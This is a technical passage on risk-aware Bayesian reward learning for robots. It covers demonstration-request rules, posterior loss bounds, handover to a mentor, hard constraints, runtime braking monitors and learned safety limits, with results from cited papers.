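A risk-averse robot may never gather the data that would change its choice. Suppose an unfamiliar action has a mean value of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, and a familiar alternative is worth 4 for certain. With a penalty of one standard deviation, the unfamiliar action scores 2, so the robot avoids it. If each observation of that action were as informative as the prior and the mean stayed at 5, nine observations would bring the standard deviation below 1 and make the action the better choice. But the robot would never get these observations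 if it could collect them only by taking the action. The sign of this failure is that the standard deviation stays the same for avoided actions while it falls for the others.

Asking for demonstrations avoids this problem only if they provide new information. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) compares several rules for choosing where the expert should start. Choosing the state with the least predictable actions led to requests only from the "jail" state described earlier. Choosing states with uncertain action values did better than random choice at first, but later requests kept returning to states where more data could not reduce the uncertainty. Choosing the start with the highest expected information gain about the reward worked best in both of the paper's environments.

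A poor posterior can stall learning even with a good rule for requesting demonstrations. When Bajgar and colleagues used expected information gain to choose up to 30 demonstrations for each method, QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk, but AVRIL stopped improving after about ten. Designers should track how much each new demonstration changes the posterior. If several in a row barely change it while the robot is still too uncertain to act, they should check the inference method, then try a different kind of evidence, such as comparisons between routes.

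## Using a cautious policy in safety-critical control

Once a posterior has passed its checks, designers can use it to limit how much their policy might lose. They might conclude, for example, that with 95% posterior probability the policy loses at most 1.1 compared with the best one. This bound applies to the rewards in their model and doesn't mean that 95% of runs will be free of accidents.

### Deriving a loss bound

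The loss here is regret. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compute it for every reward in the posterior sample:

```
for each sampled reward r_i:
    loss_i = return of the best policy for r_i − return of the chosen policy under r_i
sort the losses from smallest to largest
report a loss slightly above the 95% point of the sorted list
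```

The designers use the binomial distribution to decide how far above the 95% point of the sampled losses to go. Let x be the loss that the policy has a 95% posterior probability of not exceeding. Each independent sample has at most a 95% chance of falling below x. The j-th smallest sampled loss is at least x when at most j − 1 samples fall below x, so the designers choose the smallest j for which this is at least 95% likely. With 100 samples, j is 99.

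Suppose the robot at the fork plans to take the track, which is the best route in 90 of 100 samples. In the other ten, it loses 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.7. The 95th smallest loss is 0.5, but the designers should report the 99th smallest, 1.1. With 1,000 samples they would report the 39th largest loss, which is usually much closer to the 95% point. With fewer than 59 samples, even the largest loss isn't a safe enough bound on that point. These are counts of effective samples.

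The bound doesn't limit the loss in the remaining 5% of the posterior. It also depends on the prior, the features, the dynamics and the model of the demonstrator. Brown and Niekum tested the demonstrator model on 200 random grids with a demonstrator who acted at random 20% of the time. The bounds were highly accurate with β between 1 and 10, but often fell below the true loss with β = 50, which treats the demonstrator as nearly perfect.

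The third gap is that a policy can have a small loss and still cause frequent accidents. In the version of the fork where driving straight leaves the robot permanently stuck on 10% of runs, it is worth 6.1 and taking the track is worth 6.2, so driving straight loses only 0.1.

Brown and Niekum's simulated driving task shows the same gap. They gave the method one demonstration of safe driving and used its bounds to rank three policies. The bounds were 0.85 for a policy that never collided, 1.09 for one that ignored other cars and averaged 13.65 collisions, and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them and averaged 42.75. The ranking is correct, but the values 0.85 and 1.09 don't show that the first policy was safe and the second wasn't.

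### Deciding whether there are enough demonstrations

Trinh and colleagues use this bound as a stopping rule. After each demonstration, the robot updates its posterior and its policy and recalculates the bound. It stops asking when the bound falls below a threshold chosen by the user. Because the scale of inferred rewards is largely arbitrary, they divide the loss by the difference between the best policy and a random one:

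normalised loss = (J* − J(π)) / (J* − J(random))

A threshold of 0.3 means that the policy loses at most 30% of what a random policy would lose. Normalising the loss this way can obscure its actual size. If a run contains a single choice between two actions, the wrong one always has a normalised loss of 2, whether the actions' values differ by 0.1 or 1,000.

The stopping rule based on the loss bound was compared with two simpler rules in four simulated tasks. One stops when the policy has not changed for several demonstrations, and the other stops when the policy matches a set of held-out demonstrations. In the two tasks with discrete states, the loss-bound rule's decisions to stop were nearly always correct, and it needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule. The unchanged-policy rule needed slightly fewer demonstrations still, but its decisions were correct much less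 often. Older bounds that don't use a posterior would have required 64,963 demonstrations even for a threshold of 0.5.

The main accuracy score, F1, treats stopping too early and asking for too much as equally bad, but stopping too early is worse for safety. The rate of stopping too early stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

Trinh and colleagues also tested the rule with 11 people who gave demonstrations through an online interface. With a threshold of 0.3, the rule required demonstrations in 22% of the states in a grid task and 25% in a driving task, compared with 45% to 69% for the simpler rules. Participants rated the resulting policies slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. On average, 14% of their demonstrations in the grid task and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal, both within the range where early stopping was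 rare in simulation.

A robot that recalculates the bound after every demonstration has many chances to stop because of a lucky set of samples. Designers can guard against this by drawing a fresh, larger set before they accept the policy.

### Choosing the next demonstration

If the bound is still too high, the robot can ask for a demonstration where it would help most. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) calculate a loss bound for each possible starting state, and the robot asks about the state with the highest bound. It stops asking when every state's bound is below the threshold. Unlike methods that select states where the action is hard to predict, this one skips states where a bad outcome is unavoidable, because no policy could do better there.

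The calculation is fast because it reuses action values from the inference. In a version where people criticised the robot's own behaviour, choosing a question took 0.01 seconds. A method that estimated how much information each answer would provide took 866 seconds but reduced the loss more per question. In a grid with only a few informative states, random questions required 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst loss close to zero.

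Brown and colleagues also applied the rule to setting a table. The robot had to learn to put a vase in the middle of the table or a spoon in a bowl, and it chose which arrangements of the other objects to ask for help with. They measured loss as the distance between the robot's placement and the demonstrator's. They learned the rewards from synthetic demonstrations, then checked them on a real robot.

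Asking for help where the bound on loss is greatest can fail when the reply is a single action. Suppose a corridor leads to junction A or junction B with equal probability, and the robot's choice at each junction has an independent 4% posterior probability of losing 10. The 95% bound is 0 at both junctions, because 4% is less than 5%. From the corridor, the chance that at least one choice is wrong is about 8%, and the bound is 5. The robot therefore asks what to do in the corridor, where the only sensible action is to keep going. A demonstration of the whole route would be more useful, since it would also show what to do at one of the junctions.

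In their 2025 work on active learning, Bajgar and colleagues choose the demonstration that should reveal the most about the policy's mistakes. They use each posterior sample of action values to classify every alternative action in every state as no better than the robot's action, better by less than ε(1 − γ), or better by at least that much. They then simulate the demonstrator under each sample to estimate how much a demonstration from a given state would reduce uncertainty about these classifications.

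This method has a guarantee. As long as no policy is within ε of the best with posterior probability 1 − δ, there is a state where one more demonstration is expected to provide at least this much information:

δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))² / (4m²(m − 1)³n)

Here n is the number of states and m is the number of actions. The initial uncertainty is at most n m(m − 1) log 3, so dividing it by the minimum gain gives an upper bound on the expected number of demonstrations. With 64 states, two actions, β = 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 320 million. The guarantee shows that learning will not get stuck, but the bound is too large to help designers plan how many demonstrations to collect. The guarantee also requires a finite number of states, known dynamics and a known β.

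In simulation, the method needed far fewer demonstrations than the guarantee allows. On 10 × 10 grids with two possible starting states, a version that weights each mistake by how often the robot visits the state reached zero true loss within 50 single-action demonstrations. The unweighted version and the greatest-loss rule performed about equally, and both did worse. On 8 × 8 grids where the robot could start anywhere, the greatest-loss rule roughly matched the information-based methods. The weighted version is therefore the better choice when the robot always starts from a few places. Otherwise, the greatest-loss rule is a reasonable choice and simpler to implement.

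### Handing control to a person or a trusted policy

The same bound can trigger a handover while the robot is working. If the bound for the current state exceeds the threshold, the robot stops and calls an operator, or switches to a policy the designers already trust.

A handover to a person works only if the robot can operate safely until the person takes over. If a car travels at 30 metres per second and the driver needs five seconds to take over, the car covers 150 metres in that time. It must predict its uncertainty at least that far ahead or slow down. How often the robot defers also matters. A robot that makes ten decisions a second and defers on 1% of them would call its operator six times a minute. Designers can reduce the number of calls by having the operator take over for a whole stretch of the route.

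If a robot has a trusted policy to fall back on, its designers can require evidence that a new policy is better before the robot uses it. Trinh and colleagues tested a rule that accepts a policy when the lower bound on its percentage improvement over a baseline is high enough. The rule was accurate in their simulations, but percentage improvement depends on the zero point of the reward. Raising the return from 10 to 12 is a 20% improvement, but if every return were 90 higher, the same change would be only 2%. Dividing the gain by the difference between the returns of the best policy and a random policy removes this dependence on the zero point.

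### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proves what deferral could achieve under ideal conditions. The agent observes its rewards but doesn't know how the world works. It has a prior over a countable set of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the whole history so far. The agent can ask a mentor, either a person or a known safe policy, to choose an action at any time.

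At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It ranks the world-models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a share c of the posterior, such as 95%.
2. It finds the policy with the best worst-case value among those models.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors, and calculates how well the mentor would do.
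4. It defers if the mentor's value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if its own worst-case value is zero. Otherwise it follows its own policy.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world is in the set of world-models, that the mentor's policy is in the set of mentor-models, and that the rewards the agent receives always exceed some positive minimum. They prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the probability of asking for help approaches zero.

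The safety result covers the agent's whole lifetime and applies to any event that has never happened before and that a program could recognise within certain limits on time and memory. For each such event, the set of models contains a "doomed" model that matches the true world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until then, any evidence against the doomed model counts equally against the true one, so if c is high enough, the doomed model stays among those the agent considers. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers.

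If the doomed model has prior probability w, the probability that the agent causes the event for the first time is at most (1 − c)/w. If w is one in a million, the agent must consider models covering 99.999999% of its posterior to guarantee a risk of at most 1%. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long initial period under the mentor's control could make the effective prior much more favourable.

A real controller can't meet several of these conditions. Updating a posterior over such a large set of models is intractable, and a set small enough to compute with may not contain the true world. Human mentors are not available at every step. A robot that learns its reward from demonstrations usually observes no reward. The performance results also hold only in the limit, so designers can't use them to predict how many times the agent will ask for help or how poorly it may perform at first.

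The proof still suggests that designers can add hypotheses in which unfamiliar events are disastrous. Demonstrations that never include those events can't rule these hypotheses out.

### Evidence from navigation, driving and medicine

Most applied tests of these methods took place in simulation. In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated wheeled robot to drive through a village. The demonstrator drove almost entirely on asphalt in an area with no mud, but the test routes included mud. The table compares their method with a standard one that learns a single reward. Each figure is an average over five runs.

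| Test route | Time in mud, single reward | Time in mud, uniform prior | Time in mud, informed prior | Path length, single reward | Path length, uniform prior | Path length, informed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 21% | 6% | 327 | 336 | 343 |
| 2 | 17% | 0% | 0% | 267 | 436 | 431 |
| 3 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 465 | 455 | 493 |

The standard method left the weight for mud at its starting value of zero. It gave grass a negative weight because the demonstrator had avoided grass, so the robot preferred mud to grass. The Bayesian method avoided mud completely on two routes, although one of the detours was more than 60% longer.

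These results are weaker evidence for risk aversion than they appear. The method gives a terrain the lowest possible weight only if its uncertainty, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches a threshold that Ellis and colleagues set at 0.99. The uncertainty for mud was 0.98 with the uniform prior and 0.80 with the informed one, so the robot used the posterior mean in both cases. Since the four candidate weights ran from −2 to 1, an unfamiliar terrain started with a negative average. The robot avoided mud because of this negative average, which would lead a risk-neutral agent to avoid it too.

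With a stricter threshold of 0.95, the uniform prior would have given both grass and mud a weight of −2, and the robot would have had no basis for choosing between them.

Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, studied agents that train in varied simulations and then have to adapt to an unfamiliar environment. They compared two kinds of caution. One ranked plans by the worst half of their predicted rewards. The other subtracted a penalty for the predicted probability of a catastrophe, such as leaving the road, and needs examples of catastrophes in training.

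In one test, a simulated two-legged runner had to adapt to a disabled front foot. The agent with the catastrophe penalty earned a reward of about 1,400, compared with nearly 1,200 for an agent with no added caution and 750 for the agent that was cautious only about reward. In a driving task, agents trained on narrow cars had to turn a corner in a car twice as wide as any they had driven, and only the agent with the catastrophe penalty succeeded. Caution about total reward gave weak protection because a low reward can have many causes besides an accident. All of these tests and the 2026 driving comparison by Löhr and colleagues ran in simulation.

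Evidence from medicine is further from practice. Rigter and colleagues got their HIV results from simulated patients. Chan and van der Schaar used real hospital records, but AVRIL matching doctors' decisions doesn't show that patients would do better if doctors followed its advice.

### When a hard limit should replace a penalty

A risk penalty lets the robot trade safety for reward, which is sensible when the harm from a hazard is uncertain and moderate. A hard limit forbids certain actions, or caps the probability of harm, regardless of the reward. Designers should prefer a limit in three situations.

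**The hazard is known.** If the designers know that the robot must not drive over a cliff, inferring a penalty for the cliff from demonstrations only adds a source of error. They can remove the action. If they want to cap the expected number of crossings of a dangerous area instead, they can add one line to the linear program for occupancies:

Σ d(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ limit

Here c(s, a) is 1 for entering the area and 0 otherwise. The program stays linear and takes little extra time to solve.

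Zhang and colleagues score a plan by its predicted reward minus λ times its predicted probability of catastrophe, so a large reward could outweigh the penalty. Suppose λ is 100 and a robot's shortcut has a predicted 5% chance of a crash, which gives a penalty of 5. If the shortcut adds 3 to the reward, the robot doesn't take it. If an urgent delivery raises that gain to 8, the robot takes it, although a crash is just as likely. A limit of 0.1% on the crash probability would rule out the shortcut in both cases. For any one task, some λ usually gives the same policy as the limit, but that λ has to change whenever the rewards do.

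When a single failure anywhere in a fleet is unacceptable, even a strict limit on the risk per trip may be too weak. If each trip has a one in 10,000 chance of a fatal accident, a fleet that makes 10,000 trips has a 63% chance of at least one. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a risk of about one in a million per trip, and showing this by testing alone would take about three million trips without an accident. For such hazards, the designers need a safeguard whose reliability doesn't depend on the learned reward.

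A common safeguard is a monitor, a small separate program that checks every action before the robot carries it out. In a vehicle, the monitor can compare the distance to the nearest obstacle with the stopping distance, vt + v²/(2b), where v is the speed, t the reaction time and b the braking deceleration. At 5 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 4.1 metres to stop. The monitor brakes when the free distance falls to the stopping distance plus a margin.

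The monitor has to act while a safe response still exists, and it should have its own sensors where possible. If it shares a camera with the planner and the camera misses a person, both will fail. The monitor also changes the policy the robot follows, so the designers should recalculate the loss bound with the monitor included.

### Learning the limits from demonstrations

Experts often follow safety rules that they can't write down, and some methods try to learn these rules from demonstrations. *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) studies the case where the agent can see the task reward but not the safety costs. Its method, SafeQIL, trains a classifier to estimate whether a state resembles those in the demonstrations. In unfamiliar states, the agent receives a penalty instead of the task reward. SafeQIL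 also discourages action values in these states from exceeding the value of a matched demonstrated state.

The experiments used 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, and none of the demonstrations broke a safety rule. The table gives the average reward followed by the safety cost. VICRL is an earlier method that infers an explicit constraint.

| Task | No safety training | VICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
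|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals | 27.5, 49.2 | 21.9, 63.0 | 5.3, 34.2 | 11.4, 0 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 58.8, 392.2 | 26.3, 5.5 | 27.1, 29.3 | 24.3, 0 |
| Press buttons | 19.5, 299.3 | −14.1, 34.7 | −3.8, 70.1 | 14.1, 0 |
| Push an object | 1.5, 245.4 | −9.1, 55.8 | −0.6, 57.2 | 7.5, 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the safety cost by between 30% and 93%, but neither method matched the human, who had no violations. In three of the tasks, the human also earned more reward than SafeQIL. The results also varied widely, and in the button task SafeQIL's cost had a standard deviation of 73 across three training runs. These methods could reduce the number of violations during training, but they can't replace a monitor where a single failure is unacceptable.

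Learned limits are also ambiguous. An expert who never enters an area may consider it dangerous or may have had no reason to go there. SafeQIL treats both cases as unsafe, which helps explain the lost reward. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe other approaches, including one that looks for constraints that are, with a chosen level of confidence, at least as strict as the true ones.

CoCoRL learns a set of safe behaviours even when the rewards behind the demonstrations are unknown. The occupancy formula implies that if every demonstrated policy keeps its expected cost below the same limit, any weighted average of their occupancies does too, whatever the cost function is. A robot that stays within these averages therefore meets the experts' limit without having to identify it. The guarantee covers average cost, so it can still permit rare accidents, and it requires accurate estimates of the experts'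 occupancies.
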